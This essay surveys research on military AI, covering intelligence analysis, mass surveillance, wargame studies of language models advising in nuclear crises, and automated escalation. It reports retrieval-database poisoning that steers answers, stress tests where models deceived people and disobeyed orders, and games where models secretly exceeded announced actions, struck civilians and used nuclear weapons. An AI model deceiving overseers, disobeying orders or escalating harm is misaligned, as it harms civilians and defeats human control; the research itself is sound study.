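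Tests on military documents are few and mostly old. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, found that an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo summarised a handbook and a mission report well. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason. Newer models are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence about their accuracy. Inconsistency would still matter, because a service comparing assessments from different days might not be able to tell whether a threat had grown or the model had merely answered differently.

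Models also make claims that their sources do not support. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers from public AI assistants to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. An intelligence service could do better by restricting a model to the service's own records and having a second program check every citation. Such a check easily catches invented documents but is less reliable at catching misreadings of real ones. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, adds that machine-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight.

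An intelligence service's opponents write much of what it reads, which is a further problem that most users of AI do not have. Wei Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how easily an attacker could exploit this in a system that searches a database before answering. They added five false texts per question to a database of millions, and the system gave the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. The texts only had to be similar enough to the question for the search to pick them.

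In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer now at the RAND Corporation, imagines a country that uses AI to generate ten convincing fakes for every valuable phone call. With more chips, an eavesdropper could analyze all eleven calls but still not know which one was real. An informer who knew that a particular call had taken place could identify it. However, Mulligan thinks some informers may already be using language models to invent plausible reports and earn more money.

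The agencies are adopting AI despite these weaknesses. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said in mid-2026 that they could not wait for a "risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

### Following everyone

With very many analysts, a service can read everything people write and then decide who looks interesting, instead of having to choose whom to follow first. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers for a population of 16 million, and still could not listen to everyone.

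If the 50 million people in a country each spoke or wrote 5,000 words a day on phones and computers, they would produce 250 billion words a day. At the slowest speed in the table, about 2,000 H100s could read all of this text, and the chips would have cost about $60 million in 2025. Transcribing the calls would take more computing power. The MIRI draft would require the government to declare this cluster but not to stop using it. Even at top speed, the chips would use about 1/25 of the running computation that Aguirre's cap allows.

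A program that reads everyone's messages will flag many innocent people. If 500 of the 50 million are planning violence, and the program recognises 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces a list of about 50,500 names, only 495 of them correct. A human police force could not investigate so many. Further copies of the model could go through ten years of each person's records and clear most of the innocent, so a state might find the error rate tolerable. But it would have searched the private lives of about 50,000 people who had done nothing. The same program could also look for strike organisers or journalists' sources.

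Judging by what is public, Israel has gone furthest in collecting the material for such a system. The Guardian and its partners reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, under the internal motto "a million calls an hour". Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services the following month. Other suppliers also object, and Anthropic has declined to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance. But a state with its own chips and a downloaded model could run such a system without any company's consent.

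Armed forces would gain from the same persistence. An analyst who looks at a naval base once a week learns which ships are in port, while software that checks every picture of every base can learn each ship's routine and notice that a supply vessel has left two days early. With enough pictures, it might also help find hidden nuclear forces. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that an American team of 20 using Maven had matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The team did this in recent tests, not in combat.

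Counter-intelligence, the work of catching spies, may change most. Following a trained intelligence officer used to take several teams with vehicles and long waits, so only the most capable services did it regularly. Mulligan expects cameras, cheap drones and face recognition to let many more do so. If the officer brushes past a stranger in a crowd, a program can identify the stranger and start following them too. A service can also search stored recordings. It might identify an informer in March, then search the previous autumn's footage for everyone who visited the same park bench as the informer.

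He also argues that no program could tell which of the many paper cups dropped in the street every day has a memory card glued inside. But a service can inspect every cup that a suspected spy drops, so spies will depend more on avoiding suspicion.

Intelligence could also reach its readers differently. An agency traditionally collects material, analyses it and sends out a finished report. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), also in the CIA's journal, proposes doing all three at once, so that a new finding immediately changes what the agency collects next. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* suggests replacing the finished report with a searchable log of the analysis, including the hypotheses that analysts rejected. Such a log would make mistakes easier to trace. But continuous updates leave less time to reconsider. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior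 analyst in US naval intelligence, writes that platforms that reward speed can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain.

### What more analysts could not supply

Many intelligence failures have had little to do with a shortage of people to read what was collected. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, divides intelligence work into sensing the world and interpreting what has been sensed. AI analysts mostly help with interpretation. Even if the NSA had translated the two messages it intercepted on 10 September 2001 that same day, it would have had a warning with no target, place or method.

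Foreign leaders' intentions are especially hard to learn. Mulligan expects that however good technical collection becomes, only human sources will be able to provide some of what leaders plan, and information stored on computers that aren't connected to any network. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on the fabricated account of an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him. Ten thousand more analysts in Washington could have checked his reports for inconsistencies, but someone still needed to question him directly.

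Leaders may also refuse to believe good intelligence. In the spring of 1941 Soviet agents and the British government warned Stalin that Germany was about to attack. He dismissed the warnings as provocations, and the invasion on 22 June caught much of his army unprepared.

These cases matter most for decisions that a few people make in private. They matter less for troop movements, which satellites can detect, and least for a government watching its own citizens, because it can order phone companies to hand over the data. Even there, software may misinterpret the data. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that algorithms are more limited than human analysts in interpreting context, so NGA uses them mainly to get information to its analysts faster.

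Better intelligence can also make war less likely. Around 1960 many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US Air Force wanted a large build-up in response. After satellites photographed much of Soviet territory, a US estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. A government that can count its rival's missiles has less reason to assume the worst. If AI analysts gave smaller states the same ability, some crises might end sooner.

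The benefit depends on what the analysts are told to look for. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, feared a surprise nuclear attack and ordered its officers abroad to report possible signs of one, such as lights on late in government buildings. Some officers thought the danger was imaginary but reported the signs anyway, and their reports made Moscow more afraid. AI analysts given the same instructions would have found many more of these signs.

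## Do AI advisers push leaders towards escalation?

Armed forces have begun to use language models when deciding how to respond to a rival, as well as when working out what it is doing. Since 2024 researchers have tested how such models behave in simulated crises. Most of the models escalated the conflict, and some used nuclear weapons. How often they did so depended at least as much on how the simulation was set up as on the model.

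### What a planning staff asks of a model

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides military planning into four steps and suggests how AI could help with them. The staff first analyse the mission, including the terrain, the enemy and their own forces. They then develop several courses of action, or alternative plans for reaching the same goal. Next they wargame each plan, playing it through against the enemy's likely responses. Finally, the commander chooses one.

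Suppose a general has to hold a port while enemy troops gather 80 kilometres away. Overnight, a language model summarises 400 reports, drafts three plans, plays the enemy commander against each and compares the results on one page. The general still decides, but the model has shaped the choice. If the summary leaves out that these troops hold an exercise there every spring, all three plans will probably be too aggressive. If the model plays the enemy as reckless, waiting will look dangerous. If none of the plans involves calling the other side, the general may not think of it.

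*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American projects of this kind. The most ambitious is Thunderforge, which the Pentagon commissioned in March 2025 from a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Its developers want it to draft plans and orders and wargame them automatically, first for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense Llama, Scale AI's version of a Meta model, already generates courses of action. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for software agents to help with planning and other work. It is hard for outsiders to tell how well any of these systems plan. Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its research agency, blame military secrecy.

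Most of the public evidence comes from experiments in which researchers ask commercial models without military data to make decisions for a national leader in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep that promise and still let a model write the options that its leader reads.

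### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy wrote down its private reasoning and picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model, GPT-3.5, then summarised the consequences for the next day. The researchers did not tell the models that this was a simulation. They tested five models and ran each ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

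The researchers scored each action, from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days. In the calm world, GPT-3.5's average daily score rose from 10 to 26.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in 0.21% of its actions in the calm world, an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per game. The most violent model was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The experiment had no human players, although Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious.

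Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) included a human baseline in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities, and put them in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American aircraft carrier group. They first recommended when to shoot and whether to use a new AI weapon. After learning that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, they recommended a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams in the same game.

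The models broadly resembled the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. Among teams that began with restraint, 65% of human teams turned aggressive after the misfire, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human figure could be off by about 15 points, so only the gaps for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are large enough to mean much.

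The briefing normally listed the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often with this list than without it. Describing all the simulated advisers as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and the advisers rarely disagreed with one another. A general who asks such a model for several opinions may therefore not get independent ones.

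### Stress tests and calmer prompts

In 2025 researchers began to look for the conditions that make models behave worse or better. In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 models acted on their own. They built the scenarios so that being helpful conflicted with being harmless and honest. Some models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and some disobeyed direct orders. Stronger reasoning often increased these risks. The scenarios were stress tests, so the results are a poor guide to how often ordinary advice would go wrong.

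Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, responded to the earlier warnings by repeating the calm version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried two remedies that any user could apply. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words, which told the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting, cut the score by 57% and ended nuclear use. Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on such models.

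Their evidence supports a narrower claim. They tested one small model, and even with the better instruction its scores rose during the game. They also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals, so they could not tell a wise adviser from one that recommends restraint whatever happens.

In an October 2025 study, Drinkall tested which targets AI models attack. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three broke the legal rule against attacking civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on, and the average simulated casualty value of their strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Human commanders might make the same shift as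 a war got worse, but the study had no human players for comparison.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) has the most dramatic results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, publicly announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more severe one to simulate accidents.

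In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, a large attack on the other country. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, though in two of them an accident had turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne calls the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

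Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. Without a limit, its opponents learned that it would hold back, and it lost every game against another model. With a limit, it won 75%. Payne suspects that human raters, who tend to reward peaceful answers during training, made the model reluctant to escalate but not unwilling. He cannot test this from outside OpenAI. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

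Payne's games had no human players either. The closest human comparison is probably a 2018 study by the political scientist Reid Pauly, based on records of US government wargames from 1958 to 1972. It found that the officials and officers who played were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a game. Their scenarios differed from Payne's, but they used nuclear weapons in far fewer than 95% of their games.

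Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings and options that students at American universities had received in four crisis exercises. The models matched the students' choices between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, but only between 16% and 33% in the second. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students' choices were neither the mildest nor the harshest. Only one group of students played each country, so another group might also have chosen differently. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing risk, even as those choices became more severe, so an official who read only the explanations could easily miss the change.

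*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a much simpler game. Nine models advised Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons whose rival has none and cannot strike back. After nine scripted rounds, each model chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 destroyed the rival and won the game. The prompt stressed that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. Even when Alpha was far ahead, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in all 30 of their English runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation, but launched in 90% of runs when Alpha was losing.

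The language of the prompt also mattered. With Alpha far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned the moral consequences of a strike. Touchent suggests that this reflects how the atomic bombings are discussed in Japanese texts, but could not inspect the training data to check.

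Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI published the largest test in August 2026. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, eight models recommended one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use, for each nuclear-armed state. They answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios. The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of the escalation answers, but a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

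Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by at most 8 percentage points. The choice of country had a larger effect. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it a bias.

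### One model, very different advice

GPT-5.2 took part in all of these 2026 experiments. Three of them measured how often it chose nuclear weapons, with very different results.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses for a nuclear-armed state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power against another | 17% of games |
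| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a time limit | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Advise an armed country whose enemy cannot strike back | 93–100% of runs |

The rows count different things, since one game contains many decisions. Even so, the differences between them are much larger than those between the eight models in Jensen and colleagues' test, so a headline rate of nuclear use depends mostly on the game, not the model.

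Some of this variation is reasonable, since a human strategist's advice would also depend on whether the enemy could strike back and how much time was left. But advice should not change with the language of the briefing, or when an aide asks the same question again. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also the one that recommended nuclear use most often.

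This inconsistency matters more when a staff uses a model to produce many options. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a question. A staff that asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. If it appears, someone has to decide whether to show it to the commander.

### What the games leave out

One objection to these experiments is that nothing is at stake. People also approve of things in a survey that they might never do. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a clear majority of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Touchent presented the decision as a board game partly because several models refuse to answer direct questions about nuclear use. A model that recognises a game may well behave differently in a real crisis.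 But wargaming plans is one of the jobs armed forces want these models to do. If a model playing the enemy is too quick to use nuclear weapons, the staff will get a distorted picture of the enemy, whether or not the model would advise a real launch.

The set-up can also encourage dramatic choices. Touchent made launching the winning move in every scenario, and Payne told the models in some games that their opportunity might not come again. A fixed list of options may also leave out the advice a model would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues checked this by letting the models reject the list in a small sample of prompts, and they did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the subjects, the models made 40 proposals of their own, only one of which had a nuclear element. However, Payne's models had eight peaceful options and chose none of them. A real crisis would also produce alarming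 prompts, because officials would describe threats, deadlines and closing opportunities as they saw them, and advisers need to be reliable in those conditions.

Another weakness is that in some of these games a language model acts as referee, deciding what each move leads to, and every player then reacts to its account. In *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein 2026), AI referees ruled twice on the same 378 moves in a scripted exercise with fixed dice rolls. On the second ruling, 14% to 16% of the outcomes changed when the referees could set the difficulty of each move freely, compared with 3% to 6% when they had to start from a number in a rulebook. Some of the sudden jumps in games like Rivera and colleagues' may therefore come from the referee and not the players.

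The most important thing these experiments leave out is the leader who receives the advice. In most of these games the model's choice took effect at once, and Touchent's tests and those of Jensen and colleagues ended with the model's recommendation. A president could reject that recommendation. Automation bias makes that less likely, but these experiments don't show by how much. To find out, researchers could have teams of experts play the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, and secretly make some of the advisers favour escalation. If the teams with those advisers escalated more than the others, the danger would be real even with a person in charge.

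*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that models could help leaders see where escalation tends to run out of control, as long as people make the decisions. It adds that refusing to use them would mean relying on narrower evidence and smaller samples. The case for using models is strongest in research, because a model can play a crisis hundreds of times and leave a record of its reasoning. Even there, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) warns that experiments with models cannot replace history or experiments with people. If models hardly ever concede, as Payne's games suggest, a leader who studied thousands of their games could conclude that concessions never work.

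### Have newer models become better advisers?

The evidence shows no clear trend from older to newer models, because none of these teams ran both through the same series of games. In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was far more restrained than GPT-3.5. But in Lamparth and colleagues' game, GPT-4o matched the human experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did, and Xu and colleagues often found greater risk with stronger reasoning.

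Anthropic made all three Claude models in Touchent's experiment within about a year. When neither side was ahead, the launch rate in English was 33% for Haiku 4.5 (the least capable), 93% for Sonnet 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.6 (the most capable), so it did not rise or fall steadily with capability. Details of each model's training probably matter more than capability, but Anthropic has not published enough about that training for outsiders to check.

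Newer models seem to escalate more cleverly. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 kept to its announced action 84% of the time when the stakes were low. Once the conflict reached nuclear levels, it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its actions, and its opponents failed to adjust. The models usually predicted one another fairly well, but they did not always act on what they had noticed. Just before GPT-5.2 attacked, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, and then predicted that no strike would come. All of these models are several releases old, and none of the experiments covers GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries.

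### What a ceiling would change

A ban on superhuman systems might leave armed forces with models that advise badly, because developers could not build wiser ones. This would be a serious drawback if good advice in a crisis required more than human ability, but the wargames suggest that it does not. Human experts in Lamparth and colleagues' game were more likely than the models to stay restrained, and the players in Pauly's records avoided nuclear use without help from AI. A superhuman adviser might still find ways out of a crisis that no person would think of, and a ban would rule that out. There is no evidence yet on how often this would matter.

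Developers could also improve advice without making a model more capable. GPT-4-Base and the finished GPT-4 come from the same family, but nuclear attacks made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions and none of GPT-4's. Most of that difference probably comes from the training GPT-4 received after the base stage, which takes little computation. Suppose an army retrained DeepSeek-V3 on 100,000 examples of good crisis advice, each 1,000 tokens long. The model uses about 37 billion weights for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per weight, so one pass would need about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is 1/450 of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, and at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100 chips could do it in about 23 minutes. Lamparth and colleagues warn that such training changes the odds of a bad recommendation but can't guarantee good advice.

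An army that found its AI adviser too timid could use the same method to make it more aggressive just as easily, and an inspector who counted chips would not notice. Checking the model itself would not settle the matter either, because no method yet exists to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Two governments could therefore agree to a ceiling and keep to it without knowing what kind of advice the other was getting.

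A ceiling might also protect leaders from models that are too persuasive. The crisis experiments cannot test this, because none of them measured whether a model changed a person's mind. Experiments on ordinary debates suggest that models can be more persuasive than people well below such a ceiling. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Any of the proposed limits would let armed forces keep much stronger models than GPT-4.

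A ceiling would still prevent models from becoming far more persuasive than any human adviser. Leaders have long had persuasive advisers, and can handle them by listening to several who disagree. With AI advisers, this works only if the models are really different. A model's fluency could also hide the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues measured. If two ministers asked the same model the same question, one might get a convincing case for a nuclear threat and the other an equally convincing case against it.

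## Could automated command start or widen a war without superhuman AI?

An AI adviser can recommend a nuclear threat, but a leader still has to accept the recommendation. Some military software acts without waiting for human approval, because missiles and cyberattacks can arrive before a person can respond. If two such systems faced each other, they might turn a small incident into a battle before either government heard about it. Scharre warned of such a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018). This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe although neither side intended it. The software would need to be fast and have permission to shoot, but it would not need better judgement than a person.

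### How people drop out of the decision

Suppose two rival navies, Blue and Red, patrol the same strait. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 90 seconds to reach a ship 27 kilometres away. Blue's crews need about a minute to work out whether they are under attack, which leaves half a minute to act. Then Red moves its launchers to an island 15 kilometres away to cover more of the strait, and the flight time falls to 50 seconds. To protect its ships, Blue lets its software shoot down missiles and destroy launchers without asking the crew. Red's officers now expect to lose their launchers soon after the first shot, so, also in self-defence, they program the launchers to fire everything as soon as an attack is detected.

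One night a Red drone loses its radio link and flies straight at a Blue ship. Blue's software mistakes it for a missile, shoots it down and hits the nearest Red launcher. Red's software detects an attack and fires 40 missiles. An officer with five minutes to think would probably have wondered why Red was attacking with a single slow aircraft, but neither side's rules allow that much time.

The software might also miss the other side's attempt to stop fighting. Navies signal restraint by turning a ship round, switching off a targeting radar or leaving a shot unanswered. A program that sorts contacts by speed and heading could mistake a launcher that is holding fire for one that is reloading. A model with an expert's judgement might recognise the restraint, but it would need time to reason, and Blue automated its defences because it lacked that time.

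Whether the fighting grows depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose each response is r times as strong as the attack before it, so that after n responses the fighting is rⁿ times as intense as at the start. After 30 responses, the fighting has almost died out if r is 0.8, but is 237 times as intense if r is 1.2. Faster responses do not themselves make the fighting grow, but they leave people less time to end it. Programs that respond every two seconds get through 30 responses in a minute, while staffs that take an hour over each one need more than a day, during which a phone call could stop the fighting.

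The value of r can exceed 1 without either side choosing it. If both programs are set to answer with equal force, but each overestimates the other's attack by 20%, r is 1.2.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme scenario. Armies write "red lines" into their drones' software, each automatic response crosses the other side's next line, and the conflicts merge into a world war that kills almost everyone. The scenario assumes that armies have handed over nearly all control and that every response provokes a stronger one. Armies are far from handing over that much control, and they could avoid the escalation by programming weaker responses, if they judged attacks correctly.

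### The flash crash of 2010

Writers on flash war usually compare it with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US regulators later traced the crash partly to one investor's program, which began selling futures contracts worth $4.1 billion on a day when investors were already nervous. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another, at one point trading 27,000 in 14 seconds. US shares lost about $1 trillion in value within minutes and soon regained most of it. None of the programs was especially intelligent, and nobody had intended a crash. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that automated defences could produce a similar spiral of attacks and counter-attacks, but that the harm could be catastrophic.

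The comparison is imperfect because markets have safeguards that war lacks. In 2010 the futures exchange in Chicago automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Regulators have since added more of these "circuit breakers", but as Scharre points out, battlefields have none. An exchange can halt everyone at once because all the traders use it and accept its rules, while two countries at war have no shared authority that could stop them both. The exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Trading programs also interact every day, so engineers can learn from thousands of small failures, whereas rival armies' systems may interact for the first time in a crisis.

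Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Armies run out of missiles. They also move more slowly than markets. A program can sell a share in a fraction of a second, but a fleet needs days to cross an ocean, and an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. A flash war is therefore most plausible where weapons act about as fast as software issues commands, as in cyberattacks, jamming, missile defence and drone fights at close range.

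Automated command could start or widen a war even with people in charge. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange that nobody can fully explain afterwards, although neither side had used fully autonomous weapons. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that without a way to halt the systems on all sides, a person in the loop may only delay the escalation, or worsen it by adding confusion.

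### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the US research institute RAND, describes a wargame with human players that explored this problem. It was set in a future where China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance it, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and used these settings to signal resolve.

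An account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the moves in the wargame. China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI command system. The attack did little harm because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences fully automatic, and China only watched.

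Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. Wong recalled in RAND's interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that it was "a different game after that". China attacked the Japanese and American fleets with missiles, the damaged fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

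RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially of de-escalation. Wong said the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The moves in the Sasakawa account suggest that speed was only part of the cause. The Americans misread the blockade because they did not know what the Chinese AI was trying to achieve. China may have thought that sinking an empty ship carried little risk. Japan and the United States sank the submarine because they had decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable, and it seems that people made that decision.

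In the study, escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and mostly machines were in danger, because people could reconsider and losing machines gave less reason for revenge. It was most likely when machines decided and people were in danger. Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement, and China to the second. But those two countries kept having to react, while China decided when to escalate. A commander who read only the result might conclude that delegating more to machines had worked.

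A single exploratory game can't show how far the same players would have escalated without AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that came closer to a controlled comparison, because the organisers randomly varied what players learned about a rival's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and players still combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves. But once fighting began, players escalated more if they did not know what algorithms the rival had. Because the games tested how people react to a rival's AI, they did not cover the danger in a flash war, which comes from two automated systems reacting to each other.

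### False alarms and hurried checks

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch, then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the alarm to his superiors, as Rodriguez recounts, but he reported a malfunction instead. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. Investigators found that its satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov's superiors might also have recognised the error, but they would have had only minutes to do so.

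Petrov needed ordinary knowledge of how wars start and the freedom to doubt his screen. A narrow detector trained on pictures of rocket flames could have made the same mistake as the Soviet software. A present-day language model would probably identify five missiles as a strange first strike, if someone asked it to consider the question and gave it time.

The danger of false alarms depends on how many there are and how carefully people check each one. Suppose a country has 20 serious false alarms a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing every check and causing a launch. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰, or about 0.2%. If hurried checks raise the chance for each alarm to 1 in 1,000, the yearly risk is about 2%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but 20 alarms a year is plausible. A 1980 US Senate report counted 147 false alarms in 18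 months that officers had to evaluate as possible attacks.

| Situation | Serious false alarms a year | Chance that each gets through | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful checks | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Hurried checks | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% |
| Hurried checks, AI filter removes nine in ten alarms | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Same filter, but the remaining alarms are the most convincing | 2 | 1 in 200 | 1% | 10% |

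The machines in the second row are no more intelligent than those in the first. An AI filter could cancel out the effect of haste, as the third row shows. But a filter tends to remove the alarms that look least like an attack, and people who see only two alarms a year may take each one more seriously, which could erase about half of the filter's benefit.

Warning systems already trade accuracy against speed. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, examines a US instruction from 2011, much of which newer procedures may have replaced. The instruction prioritizes speed for short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, accepting more false reports, but requires unambiguous warning of an attack on the United States itself. According to the instruction, designers can adjust the rate of false reports but can never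 eliminate them.

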